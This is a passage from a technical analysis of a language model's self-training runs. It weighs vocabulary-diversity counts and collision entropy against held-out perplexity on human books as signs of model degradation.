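The phrase counts barely changed, while collision entropy rose, which suggests more variety, and the number of distinct words fell, which suggests less. Part of this disagreement arises because rare words disappeared while the most common ones came to make up less of the text. The word "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of the text, and the ten most common words in the original model's text, all of them function words, account for the whole rise in collision entropy.

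A drop in the number of distinct words, together with a less dominant most common word, doesn't by itself show damage. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, both changes occurred, with distinct words falling by about 36%, yet perplexity on held-out human text improved by 40%. The model may have been adapting to the style of its training text.

Loss on human text distinguishes the two cases. In the self-training runs, perplexity also rose to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its starting value on three other books, so the decline was not limited to one novel. The model had become much worse at predicting human prose, even though its phrases were no more repetitive. Fewer function words could also mean broken grammar, which none of these counts measures. Reading a few dozen samples and checking those with the highest perplexity under a reference model would help show whether the grammar is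 broken.
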